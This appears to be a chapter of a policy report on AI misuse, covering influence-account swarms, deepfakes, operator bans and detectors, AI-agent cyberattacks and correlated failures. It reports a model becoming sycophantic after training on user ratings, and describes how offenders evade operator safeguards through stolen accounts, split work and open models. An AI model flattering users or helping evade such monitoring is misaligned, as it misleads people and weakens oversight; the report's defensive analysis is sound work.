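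Suppose a town's online group has 100 active members, 20 of whom oppose a new housing estate. If someone adds 60 fake members who also oppose it, opposition appears to rise from a fifth of the group to half. Some of the real members may then change their minds, or keep quiet because they think they are outnumbered. Older automated accounts were often easy to spot because they posted the same text. A language model can write in a different style for each account and answer other members' questions.

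The accounts cost much more than the text. If the 60 accounts each post 100 messages at 3 cents a message, the writing costs $180. At the $70–100 that romance scammers paid for an identity, the accounts would cost $4,200–6,000, though simpler ones are probably cheaper. The social media company may also remove any account it detects. But local groups are small, so a few dozen accounts may be enough to change what looks like the majority view.

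So far this is mostly a warning, and Schroeder and colleagues say the eventual impact is not settled. According to Anthropic, a company in Istanbul did use Claude to build a system that ran about 1,000 fake accounts aimed at voters in Malaysia. It used census data and millions of voter records to pick themes for each constituency. One request was for a million artificial views on the prime minister's account. The company's dashboards recorded large numbers of views, but Anthropic could not verify them and found no evidence that the campaign had spread into real communities.

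Such accounts may find it hardest to succeed on well-known platforms and in national elections, because many people are looking for them there. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) extends the warning to democracy and development in Africa. Several of the operations that Anthropic stopped also targeted African countries, and one was preparing fake grassroots posts for Kenya's 2027 election.

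### AI advertisements in the 2026 midterms

Political campaigns can reliably get attention by paying for it. They spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 US elections, according to a Nieman Lab item that cites the journalism institute Poynter (Deck, 2026). That puts the 2024 total at no more than about $62,000. Groups affiliated with the Republican Party produced 90% of the ads.

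These figures measure how quickly campaigns adopted AI, not how many votes it changed. The campaigns might have spent the same money promoting ads that people had filmed. *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that an October count by the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, covered 220 ads made at least partly with AI. More than 70% of AI campaign videos did not disclose the use of AI, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026). Viewers could therefore have mistaken some invented scenes for real ones, but an ad without a disclosure was not necessarily deceptive.

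If the $137 million was all spent on those 220 ads, they cost an average of more than $600,000 each to promote. Even free production would save little by comparison. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* points to growing evidence that AI ads can backfire with voters, partly because Americans distrust AI.

### When making the content is most of the harm

Some harms require almost no further steps once the content is made. Someone who makes a fake nude picture of a classmate does not have to win her trust or move any money. The picture can humiliate her even if it is shared in only one group chat and everyone who sees it knows it is fake.

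Making a sexualised picture of a real person used to take much more work than sharing it. If a skilled person needed three hours to edit a photograph and one minute to share it, a tool that makes the picture in a minute would let them make and share about 90 in the time one used to take. Novices can use such tools too, and for a time users of xAI's chatbot Grok could get these pictures just by asking. When pictures are this easy to make, the number of victims depends mainly on how many people want to make them, whether they fear being caught, and whether the tools and websites they use stop them.

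Abusive messages are similar, because they do their harm as soon as the victim reads them, and the sender does not need a reply. A person who wants to frighten a journalist can use a model to write hundreds of different threats, which are harder to filter than copies of a single threat.

Someone who publishes private information also has little left to do to cause harm. The French-speaking hacktivist described earlier used Claude to build a search engine for stolen data. It combined data the hacktivist had stolen with tens of millions of records from other breaches, including national health identifiers, so anyone could search by name for people linked to a political movement. Anthropic says one person built the entire system. Strangers could then find and harass the people in it without further help from its creator.

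In other cases the later steps are difficult, but whoever has the software can already do them. A consultant, probably based in Mali's capital, used Claude to build a surveillance system for the country's intelligence service. It covered about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks and could produce a file on any phone number without checking for a court order. A private person could have had the same code written but could not have connected it to the phone networks.

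## What a central operator can stop, and what it cannot

A person who uses ChatGPT or Claude to write a scam sends every request to a company's computers. The company can read the request, refuse it and close the account, which no maker of typewriters or word processors could do. AI misuse could therefore be easier to contain than the same harm done by scattered people without AI, even though it costs less to commit.

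Banks and email providers already stand between online offenders and their victims. Banks can block payments, and email providers filter messages. Microsoft screens an average of 5.2 billion emails a day (Microsoft, 2026). But a bank or email provider usually encounters a fraud when it is nearly complete, while an AI operator may encounter it while the fraudster is still planning. The operator also supplies some of the labour, so closing the fraudster's account takes that labour away, at least for a while.

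### Many offenders, one supplier

Operators can learn a great deal about a crime from their logs. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a gang, very likely in Cambodia, that ran a fake dating agency aimed at young Indonesian men. The gang used ChatGPT to write advertisements and flirtatious messages, and also to run its business. Staff used it to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers, analyse the accounts, and write daily reports that listed how much the gang hoped to take from each victim in the final demand. A few users asked it for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer".

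An operator that finds a gang like this can ban its accounts and try to keep it from coming back. After discovering another scam network in Poipet, Cambodia, OpenAI banned its accounts and blocked new registrations, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. Operators can also warn others. Anthropic says it shared intelligence from its cases with authorities and other companies where appropriate.

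Operators can also change the model itself. Google says it uses what it learns from misuse to strengthen its models and its classifiers, which are programs that detect harmful requests. If 1,000 fraudsters rely on the same model to write letters, one change could make it refuse all of them on the same day, whereas the police would have to find them one at a time if each had their own way of writing. An operator's mistakes affect every user just as quickly as its fixes do.

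### Drafts and finished posts

A social media company usually sees a post when it goes online, but not how its author prepared it. An AI operator can usually see any preparation done with its model, but not what the user does with the result elsewhere.

| | AI operator | Social media company |
|---|---|---|
| Plans and drafts made with the model | Sees them | Rarely sees them |
| Posts written without the model | Does not see them | Sees them |
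| Links between the accounts that post | Sees them if one user prepares the posts | Has to infer them |
| Number of people who view a post | Has to look it up | Knows it |

In one Russian operation, a user asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in a single request. OpenAI later found six of them on six different X accounts. On X, they appeared as different texts from separate accounts, but OpenAI could see that one user had requested them all. OpenAI needed X's public view counts, however, to learn that one tweet had over 150,000 views and another had 57. The first came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, the second from an account with 827.

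The two views can therefore complement each other. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* described an investigation that began with some AI-generated social media posts and led to a supposed expert institute in Israel. The institute had a website full of copied academic work and an index that rated countries' "sovereignty" and favoured Russia. The campaign seems to have reached few people.

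An operator sees little of a campaign when people do most of the work. In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* reported on a Russian group that ran a fake research centre in Latin America. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the group used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports for an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see it create campaign content. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of what the centre published was original research by local employees, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians.

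OpenAI rated this operation's impact as Category 5 on a scale of 1 to 6, higher than any other operation it had disrupted, even though the group used OpenAI's models mostly for paperwork. The ban exposed the group and took away a convenient editing tool, but the group could still pay its researchers and write its own reports.

### What a refusal achieved

OpenAI's February report also describes a rare case where the operator could see what happened after a refusal. In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a smear campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who soon became prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but at the end of the month the user returned and asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign.

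After ChatGPT refused the plan, the campaign apparently went ahead without it. OpenAI learned this only because the user returned for help with reports, which described a much larger programme with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and Chinese open-weight models running on its own computers.

The campaign had little visible effect. The user said social media companies removed almost 200 of its accounts in the first few days. OpenAI found YouTube videos with no more than four views and a cartoon with 108. OpenAI may have missed other posts, but on this evidence the social media companies probably did more to limit the campaign than ChatGPT's refusal did.

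### 832 banned accounts

The most detailed report on misuse from any operator covers hacking. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers left out banned accounts that lacked enough detail to classify using a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques.

| Use of Claude | Share of the 832 accounts |
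|---|---|
| Avoiding detection by security systems | 84.4% |
| Developing malicious software | 67% |
| Moving between computers inside a victim's network | 6.5% |

Most of these users wanted help before an attack, especially with writing and hiding malicious software. Few used Claude to make decisions inside a network they had already entered, but those who did were among the most worrying. The 54 users who moved between a victim's computers averaged a risk score of 56.4 out of 100, compared with 46.8 for the whole group.

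The score is the sum of the user's threat profile, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential impact. Guru and colleagues add these because multiplying them would give a score of zero to anyone with no known victim, including someone who has built working malicious software but not used it yet. The four-factor formula multiplies because it estimates harm, and an attack that never happens causes none. The risk scores therefore help identify which users deserve attention, but they don't estimate how much damage those users will do.

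The share of users with at least a medium score rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues say better detection may explain part of the rise. Suppose 300 low-risk and 300 higher-risk offenders used Claude in each half of the year, and Anthropic caught 200 of the low-risk offenders each time. If it caught 100 of the higher-risk offenders in the first half and 250 in the second, the higher-risk share of those caught would rise from 33% to 56% even though the offenders had not changed.

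Better detection could explain the whole increase only if Anthropic had become about two and a half times as good at finding higher-risk users and no better at finding the rest. That is a big change for six months, so at least some of the increase is probably real. The users' requests also shifted from phishing and preparation to exploring networks and extracting data. This shift also suggests a real increase, but it is not independent evidence because it comes from the same accounts.

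Technical skill was a poor guide to the rest of a user's risk score, with a correlation of only 0.28, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The number of techniques a user tried was no better a guide. The typical user tried 16. A state-linked spying group with the maximum score of 100 tried 30, and so did several users with low scores. The spies stood out because they had connected Claude to hacking tools and let it carry out many stages of an attack by itself.

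This makes an operator's job harder, because the most dangerous user may ask about the same things as hundreds of others. Anthropic has responded by looking for signs that an agent is running a whole attack. On its most capable models, it also blocks some requests as they arrive, such as those for ransomware or mass data theft. Security professionals often need to do the same things as attackers, so Anthropic checks who they are and gives approved defenders more access.

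### Misuse that nobody detected

Other operators have reported similar changes. In its report covering July 2025 to June 2026, Microsoft finds that sophisticated attacks are getting cheaper and agents are starting to automate more of the work. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers who have moved from asking a chatbot questions to running groups of agents.

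These companies know about different parts of the internet, so their agreement is some evidence. But misuse that nobody detected is missing from all their reports. An operator that bans 800 accounts may have found nearly all the offenders or one in a hundred, and there is no way to tell which from the number of bans alone. If the number doubles, misuse may have doubled, or the operator may have become twice as good at finding it.

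The reports also offer weak evidence of how much harm the offenders did. For the fake dating agency, OpenAI relied mainly on what the scammers typed into ChatGPT. Their messages suggested that they were talking to hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this, and the scammers may have exaggerated to please their bosses.

### One true alert in a hundred

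When offenders are rare, even a very accurate detector can flag mostly innocent people. Suppose an operator has a billion users, 10,000 of them offenders, and a detector that catches 99% of the offenders and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. The detector would produce 9,900 true alerts and about a million false ones, so only about one alert in a hundred would be right.

An operator that banned everyone the detector flagged would remove nearly all the offenders, but also a million people who had done nothing wrong. Having staff review each alert for ten minutes instead would take about 168,000 hours, or a year's work for about 84 people. A large company could do that once, but if as many alerts came every month, it would need about 1,000 people.

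A second check helps a great deal. Suppose it catches 90% of the remaining offenders and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent people.

| | Offenders | Innocent users |
|---|---|---|
| All users | 10,000 | 999,990,000 |
| Flagged by the first check | 9,900 | about 1,000,000 |
| Flagged by both checks | 8,910 | about 10,000 |

Nearly half of the remaining alerts are correct. If the second check is automatic, reviewing them at ten minutes each takes about 3,200 hours, or less than a year's work for two people. But the second check also raises the number of missed offenders from 100 to 1,090. The calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, but if one wrongly flags a novelist or security researcher, the other may well do the same.

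The problem gets worse as the misuse gets rarer. With a million offenders among the billion users, about half of the first detector's alerts would be correct. With only ten offenders, such as people trying to make a biological weapon, it would give about ten true alerts and still a million false ones. So the most serious misuse can be the hardest to find by this method.

Operators can reduce the damage from false alerts by refusing requests on fairly weak evidence but requiring much stronger evidence before banning anyone. Someone whose harmless question is refused can usually rephrase it, while someone who loses an account may lose months of work.

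An operator also sees what each account does over time, which makes heavy misuse easier to catch. If a detector flags 5% of harmful requests, and each request has the same independent chance of being flagged, a person who makes one harmful request has a 95% chance of escaping detection, while a person who makes 100 has less than a 1% chance. A business that sends millions of fraudulent messages through one operator is therefore much more likely to be caught than someone who writes a single threat to a former partner.

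### From blocked requests to less harm

Catching an offender prevents harm only if the offender does not carry on some other way. A rough formula for the overall effect is:

**share of misuse prevented = share that goes through operators × share they block × share of blocked misuse that does not move elsewhere**

Operators would prevent 16% of all misuse if 80% of it went through them, they blocked half of that, and 40% of the blocked misuse did not move elsewhere (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4). If only 10% of the blocked misuse stopped for good, they would prevent 4% with the same detectors. Nobody has measured these shares, and operators know little about how much blocked misuse moves elsewhere, because people who leave usually don't report back, although the user in the Takaichi case did.

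The formula leaves out some of the benefit. Offenders who switch models may lose time or end up with a worse one, and the forum members Hughes and colleagues studied complained about both.

### Stolen accounts and divided work

Some offenders use accounts that belong to other people. In one of Anthropic's cases, criminals stole a company's access key for AI models and used it to attack other organisations for about three weeks. Google describes middlemen who sell anonymous access to the best models and automated systems that register large numbers of accounts.

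Muncaster (2026) reported in *Infosecurity Europe* that Halcyon, a company that sells protection against ransomware, found stolen ChatGPT accounts for as little as 10 cents. At that price, a fraudster who lost one every day would spend $36.50 a year on replacements. A spam-advertised shop that lost its bank needed days or weeks to arrange a new bank account, so a ban from an AI operator can be a much smaller setback.

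Halcyon also found 38 posts about AI crime tools on underground markets in December and 1,486 in February. These are advertisements and discussions, not sales, and Hughes and colleagues found that earlier enthusiasm for such products came to little. The sellers are hard to shut down, however, because they use websites, forums and messaging channels at the same time, and if one closes, the others continue.

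A stolen or resold account hides who is making a request, but the request still passes through the operator's computers, so the operator can refuse it. The operator may also notice when activity on the account becomes unusual. A ban may cut off many of a reseller's customers at once.

Operators know less when offenders divide their work among several companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported that the company was increasingly finding people who used more than one AI model. A Russian operation, for example, used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for another company's video model. Each company may see only a part that looks harmless. But any company that discovers the operation can warn the others, so how much information operators lose depends on how quickly competing companies share what they find.

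### How long a lead lasts

People can run open-weight models without sending requests to the developer, so an operator's control depends on how much better closed models are than open ones.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the best closed models less than a year ahead of open ones. If that gap holds, an ability that first appears in a closed model will be available without an operator within a year. In the meantime, the operator can watch who tries to misuse the ability, and defenders can prepare. A lead of a few months is useful for fixing a known flaw in a program, but short for replacing old hospital computers or changing how banks check identity.

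The gap between the best closed models and free ones matters only for crimes that need the newest models. The small, free models that Czybik and colleagues used were already good enough to make phishing emails more effective, so it makes no difference to a phishing fraudster whether that gap is three months or three years. An attack that depends on finding unknown flaws in well-protected software is more likely to need the best model available.

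Only one of the misuse cases Anthropic reported up to August 2026 involved its most powerful models, the Fable and Mythos classes. That case was illicit distillation. Distillation means training a new model on another model's answers, which can help a competitor catch up. The lack of other cases fits the view that operators can protect their strongest models for a time, and Anthropic says safeguards greatly reduce what these models will do for hackers. But the reports would also show no other cases if Anthropic had failed to detect them.

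### The rise in attacks since September 2026

Attackers are already using AI that no operator supervises. In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (November 2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that helps organisations protect their computers, warned them about attacks by AI agents. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

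The attackers use software that directs a language model through the stages of an attack. Security professionals designed it to test defences with permission. The NCSC attributes the lower cost of attacks largely to the wide availability of this software, together with cheap, capable open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The most prominent program, Artex, was reportedly used to break into the European Commission in October. The FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

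None of the weaknesses these attackers exploited was new, and the agents' tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacks. But the agents were faster and more thorough than people, learned from failures immediately, and were cheap to run in large numbers. An exposed password that might have gone unnoticed for years can now take minutes to find. In McKenna and Hartzog's terms, this is "more" rather than "different", because the agents attempt the same kinds of break-ins many more times.

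Google's researchers found something similar in the same month. Markovic (2026) reported in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* that one system attacked flaws without human input, and that fixes for those flaws already existed. Its victims were therefore organisations that had not yet installed the fixes.

The NCSC's finding is good evidence that the attacks are happening, because it is based on reports from organisations in several sectors rather than one company's customers. But "a marked rise" is not a measure of how many attacks there were or how much damage they did. The agents are noisy and so easy to detect. The NCSC may be missing stealthier attacks, just as the operators' reports leave out undetected misuse.

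### When one company is in control

A central operator has more power to stop offenders who could not carry on with an open model after losing access to a closed one. These offenders need one of a few companies, so their situation is close to depending on a single operator. The companies can refuse the work, and a better safeguard affects everyone who wants to do the same thing. This dependence is most likely when an attack needs the newest models, or when an offender has to make so many requests that somebody will probably notice.

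If an older model is good enough to do the harm, one company no longer has control, and many separate people each have machine labour. This is already true of phishing, written threats and attacks on known software flaws. An operator can still stop careless offenders and those who don't want the trouble of switching to another model. The rest are as scattered as internet criminals were before AI, but each can get much more done. Stopping them depends on the people and companies they still have to get past, such as banks, email providers, social media companies and whoever is responsible for installing security updates.

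The boundary between these situations moves as open models improve. The Chinese studio behind the fake dating apps relied on Claude in April 2026, but flirtatious messages don't require a leading model, so a ban might now set such a business back only a few weeks while it rebuilds. With open models less than a year behind the leading ones, an operator can delay offenders' access to most abilities but can't prevent it permanently. The delay helps most when defenders know what is coming and use the time.

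## What happens when everyone relies on one model

A thousand fraudsters working alone make different mistakes, and so do a thousand people giving bad advice. On any given day some do more harm than usual and others less, so the total harm stays fairly steady. When everyone uses the same model, one flaw in it or one decision by its operator can affect all of them at once. A large number of simultaneous failures from a shared cause is called a correlated failure.

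### The same average with larger swings

Suppose a million people ask for advice every day and 1% of the answers are harmful. The average is 10,000 harmful answers a day, whether the advice comes from a million separate people or from one model. The two cases differ in how far a single day's total can be from that average.

Let N be the number of cases and σ² the variance of the harm in each case, which measures how widely the harm spreads around its average. Let ρ be the correlation between any two cases, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always go wrong together. Then:

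**variance of total harm = Nσ²[1 + (N − 1)ρ]**

If N cases are unrelated and each has variance σ², the variance of their total is Nσ². If any two cases have correlation ρ, each case also varies partly in step with the N − 1 others, which adds N(N − 1) terms of ρσ² each. A million cases produce about a trillion of these terms, so as N grows, even a weak positive correlation soon contributes more than Nσ² to the variance.

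The typical swing is the square root of the variance. With a million cases, raising ρ from 0 to 0.01 multiplies the variance by about 10,000 and the typical swing by about 100.

| Correlation (ρ) | Average harmful answers a day | Typical swing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | about 100 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | about 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | about 10,000 |
| 1 | 10,000 | about 100,000 |

With a correlation of 1, no answers are harmful on 99 days out of 100, and all million are harmful on the remaining day. A crisis line that can handle 10,000 calls every day cannot handle a million at once, so the same average number of harmful answers can do more damage when they all come on one day. But a sudden failure is also easier to notice, while 10,000 harmful answers a day from 10,000 different advisers could go on for years without anyone seeing a pattern.

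The formula shows why a small correlation matters, but it assumes that every pair of cases has the same correlation, ρ. Nobody has measured ρ for harm done with AI.

### From one operating system to one algorithm

Computer security specialists debated the risks of relying on one system long before chatbots. In *CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly* (September 2003), Dan Geer and six colleagues warned that a worm exploiting one flaw in Microsoft's Windows could attack most of the world's computers, because most of them ran Windows. They compared this to a monoculture, a field planted with a single crop that one disease can destroy, and wanted governments and companies to use a wider mix of systems. A trade association that had long opposed Microsoft published the paper, but the argument about shared flaws does not depend on its publisher.

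Shared judgements can cause a similar problem without any attacker. Suppose each of five employers wrongly rejects 10% of good applicants. If they judge independently, one good applicant in 100,000 is rejected by all five (0.1 to the fifth power). If all five use the same software, 10,000 in 100,000 are. The number of wrongful rejections is the same in both cases, but with shared software they all fall on the same 10% of good applicants.

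Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) shows that relying on one model can also lower the average quality of decisions. It models two firms hiring from the same group of candidates. Each firm can use its own human evaluator or a shared algorithm that is slightly more accurate. Either firm does better by switching to the algorithm, whatever the other does. Yet if both switch, they can end up with worse employees than if both had kept their evaluators, because two separate opinions contain more information than one opinion used twice. If the algorithm is much more accurate than people, sharing it is still the better choice. The result is a mathematical proof about a simplified market, so it shows that the loss is possible but not how often it happens.

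### A button, a bikini and 4.4 million images

The clearest case of correlated misuse involves Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok has an account on X, a social network owned by the same group of companies. A user can tag this account under someone's photograph and ask for an altered version, which Grok posts in the same public thread.

According to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), Grok's account on X had been able to edit images since about April 2025. In July, xAI introduced a better model that kept people's faces recognisable. On 23 and 24 December, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including those of other people. On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok-generated image of himself in a bikini.

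Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, 14 times as many as the 311,762 it posted in the previous nine days, according to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a *New York Times* article by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026). Many users had asked it to undress women and children or pose them sexually.

People chose to make each request, but their choices were far from independent. Everyone had the same tool, and the results were public, so each picture showed other users what the tool could do. The button cannot explain the whole surge, because it was already there for most of the quieter nine days. Musk's post did not give people the idea either. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found that 53% of a sample of more than 20,000 images showed people in minimal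 attire, and the sample mostly came from the week before the post. His post probably brought in many more people to do what others were already doing.

Hughes and colleagues use Grok to illustrate the difference between harm that requires specialists to adapt a model and harm that a model allows "out of the box". Grok's operator supplied the tool and the audience, and published the output by default.

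xAI had prepared for individual offenders. According to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, its privacy assessment relied partly on closing the accounts of bad actors, and rated the occasional sexualised deepfake as a low risk. It did not consider that a large number of users might make them at the same time.

### How many of the images were sexual

The two main estimates differ by more than a million images. One comes from an analysis by Conger and colleagues, and the other from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that Musk sued unsuccessfully in 2023 over its research on X.

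| | Conger and colleagues | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 31 December to 8 January | 29 December to 8 January |
| Images posted by Grok | 4.4 million | 4.6 million |
| Images examined | 525,000 | 20,000, chosen at random |
| What counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of anyone |
| Share that counted | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million | 3.0 million |

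Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find images that contained women and another to decide whether they were sexual, then checked some of the results by hand. They call their figure conservative. The Center based its figure on 12,995 images in its sample, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. With a random sample that large, chance could change the share by less than a percentage point, so most of the gap must come from what each group counted. The Center included pictures of people in swimwear or underwear. Neither method could establish whether the person pictured had agreed to the image.

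The Center also found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, from which it estimated a total of more than 23,000. This estimate is less precise because the count is so small. Even if the Center judged every child's age correctly, the sample is consistent with a total anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

One of the largest forums for fake sexual videos of real people hosted 43,000 of them at its peak in 2023. On the lower estimate, Grok posted that many sexualised images of women about every five hours. The two are not equivalent, because a video takes more work than a picture, but the forum needed years and a community of enthusiasts to reach its total.

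### The restrictions and their effect

X and xAI told the Canadian regulator that they noticed the problem on 28 December and began searching for offending posts. On 8 January they limited image creation through Grok's account to paying subscribers and blocked requests for sexualised images of real people. They said they extended the block to Grok's other versions on 14 January.

The account's output changed quickly. By 13 and 14 January, about 10% of the images AI Forensics sampled showed people in minimal attire, down from more than half. Conger and colleagues also found that the account had largely stopped putting women in bikinis but still put them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

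Evidence about the rest of the system is less reassuring. Conger and colleagues reported on 22 January that Grok's own app and website still produced sexual images in private, which conflicts with the companies' account. X said in March that violations had fallen by about half, but the Privacy Commissioner of Canada pointed out that X had not given the starting number. xAI provided no figures for the app and website. In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported on an investigation that still found explicit images there.

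Changing the model also doesn't remove pictures it has already made. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still accessible, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. People may have saved copies of the others. And one company's fix covers only its own model. Marsh notes in *Sexualized images on X*, an article for the research group AlgorithmWatch, that the problem of such images on X goes well beyond Grok.

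### One company to address

If the three million images had come from 100,000 users, investigating each user for ten hours would have taken police a million hours, or a year's work for about 500 officers. Regulators could instead write to X, as Britain's Ofcom did on 5 January. Within three weeks, three regulators had opened formal cases.

| Regulator | Case opened | Position by early December 2026 |
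|---|---|---|
| Ofcom (UK) | 12 January | Open at its October update, with no findings |
| Privacy Commissioner of Canada | 15 January | Found in June that both companies had broken privacy law |
| European Commission | 26 January | Undecided |

Karadeglija (2026) reports in *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law* that the companies behind Grok told Canada's privacy commissioner that users were mainly responsible for what they made. The commissioner disagreed, because the companies had built the tool, ran it and offered it as part of a business. He also argued that relying on criminal law alone would mean acting only after significant harm.

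Having one company to address helped regulators open investigations more than it helped them resolve them. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada recommended suspending Grok's image tool until the companies could show that their safeguards worked. The companies refused, but committed to carrying out all the other recommendations. In Britain, Ofcom decided in February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction (Digital Policy Alert, 2026), and it has pursued only X. It could fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026).

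European law already required X to assess risks of this kind in advance, but Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok. She doubts that new rules will help if regulators do not enforce the old ones. Since 2 December, the EU has also banned AI systems for making such images, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026), the ban also covers systems that companies put on the market without reasonable measures to prevent such images, so a general chatbot with weak safeguards could fall under it.

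The main restrictions came before any of these rulings. Regulators, journalists and victims were pressing X by 8 January, and AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) reports that several countries banned Grok. The timing suggests that pressure led to the restrictions, but nobody outside the companies knows which part of it did.

### An update that agreed with everyone

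A shared model can also fail when no user means any harm. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered them and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. OpenAI trains a model by scoring its answers and adjusting it to produce more like the ones that score well. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI thinks this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main score that had limited flattery.

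The update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations before release, but none of them measured sycophancy. Although some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, OpenAI released it because a small group of users had tried it and liked it.

A larger trial of the same kind might not have helped. Asking more users cancels out their individual quirks, but not a preference that most of them share, which is why their errors were correlated in the formula's terms. A person who enjoys one flattering conversation also has no way of knowing that millions of others are being flattered too.

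By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had realised something was wrong. That night it changed the standing instructions the model receives before every conversation, which removed much of the problem. On Monday it started to restore the previous version. This took about 24 hours, and the whole episode lasted less than a week.

Nobody knows how much harm the update did. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the model endorsing harmful statements, but we can't tell from examples of bad answers how many people acted on them. If one weekly user in 100,000 made a serious mistake because of the update, that would be 5,000 people. A flattering friend can do the same damage to one person, but people's friends are unlikely to all start flattering them on the same weekend.

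### How fast an operator chooses to act

In both cases, centralisation sped up the harm and then its correction. OpenAI took two days to change the behaviour of a model with hundreds of millions of users, and about as long to change it back. After the Morris worm, by contrast, the administrators of thousands of machines had to clean their own.

The speed of correction depended as much on the company as on the technology. OpenAI started to undo its update three days after completing the release. X and xAI took 11 days from noticing the images to introducing their main limits, which the Canadian commissioner considered too slow. Building filters is harder than restoring an old version, but xAI could have switched off image editing on the first day.

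X may have had a reason to wait. On 6 January, its head of product announced that the site had just had its highest engagement ever, although he did not mention the images. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns X and xAI, in November, alleging that xAI had deliberately given Grok weak safeguards to attract users. The company's public response stressed the protection of children, and no court has ruled on the claim. Staffing may have mattered too. Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, according to internal documents Vergnolle cites.

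### A few good systems or many neglected ones

Despite these failures, replacing a few large systems with many small ones could make things worse. A large operator can afford security staff, tests many changes before release, and can repair its model for everyone at once. Small developers often can't do the same, and only one of the developers behind the flawed browser add-ons replied to the warnings.

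Suppose 100 million people either share one AI system or are divided evenly among 1,000 small ones. Each system has a 10% chance of developing a serious flaw in a given year, but the shared system's operator repairs flaws much faster.

| | One shared system | 1,000 small systems |
|---|---|---|
| Users of each system | 100 million | 100,000 |
| Chance of a serious flaw in a year | 10% | 10% each |
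| Time to repair it | 5 days | 100 days |
| Average exposure in a year | 50 million user-days | 1 billion user-days |
| People exposed on a bad day | 100 million | about 3 million |

Measured in user-days (one person using a flawed system for one day), the small systems expose people to 20 times as much risk on average. The shared system is usually fine, but when it fails, it exposes over 30 times as many people at once. The shared system is therefore better for harms that simply add up, such as small thefts. The small systems may be safer, despite their neglect, for harms that become much worse when they happen together, such as every hospital losing its software on the same day.

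If the large operator took 100 days to repair a flaw, its system would have the same average exposure as the small ones, and its worst day would still be worse than theirs. The case for a few large systems therefore depends on their operators maintaining them well.

### Different models, the same wrong answers

Having many small systems offers protection only if they fail at different times. Apps built on the same company's model tend to fail together, even if there are a thousand of them, and models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes.

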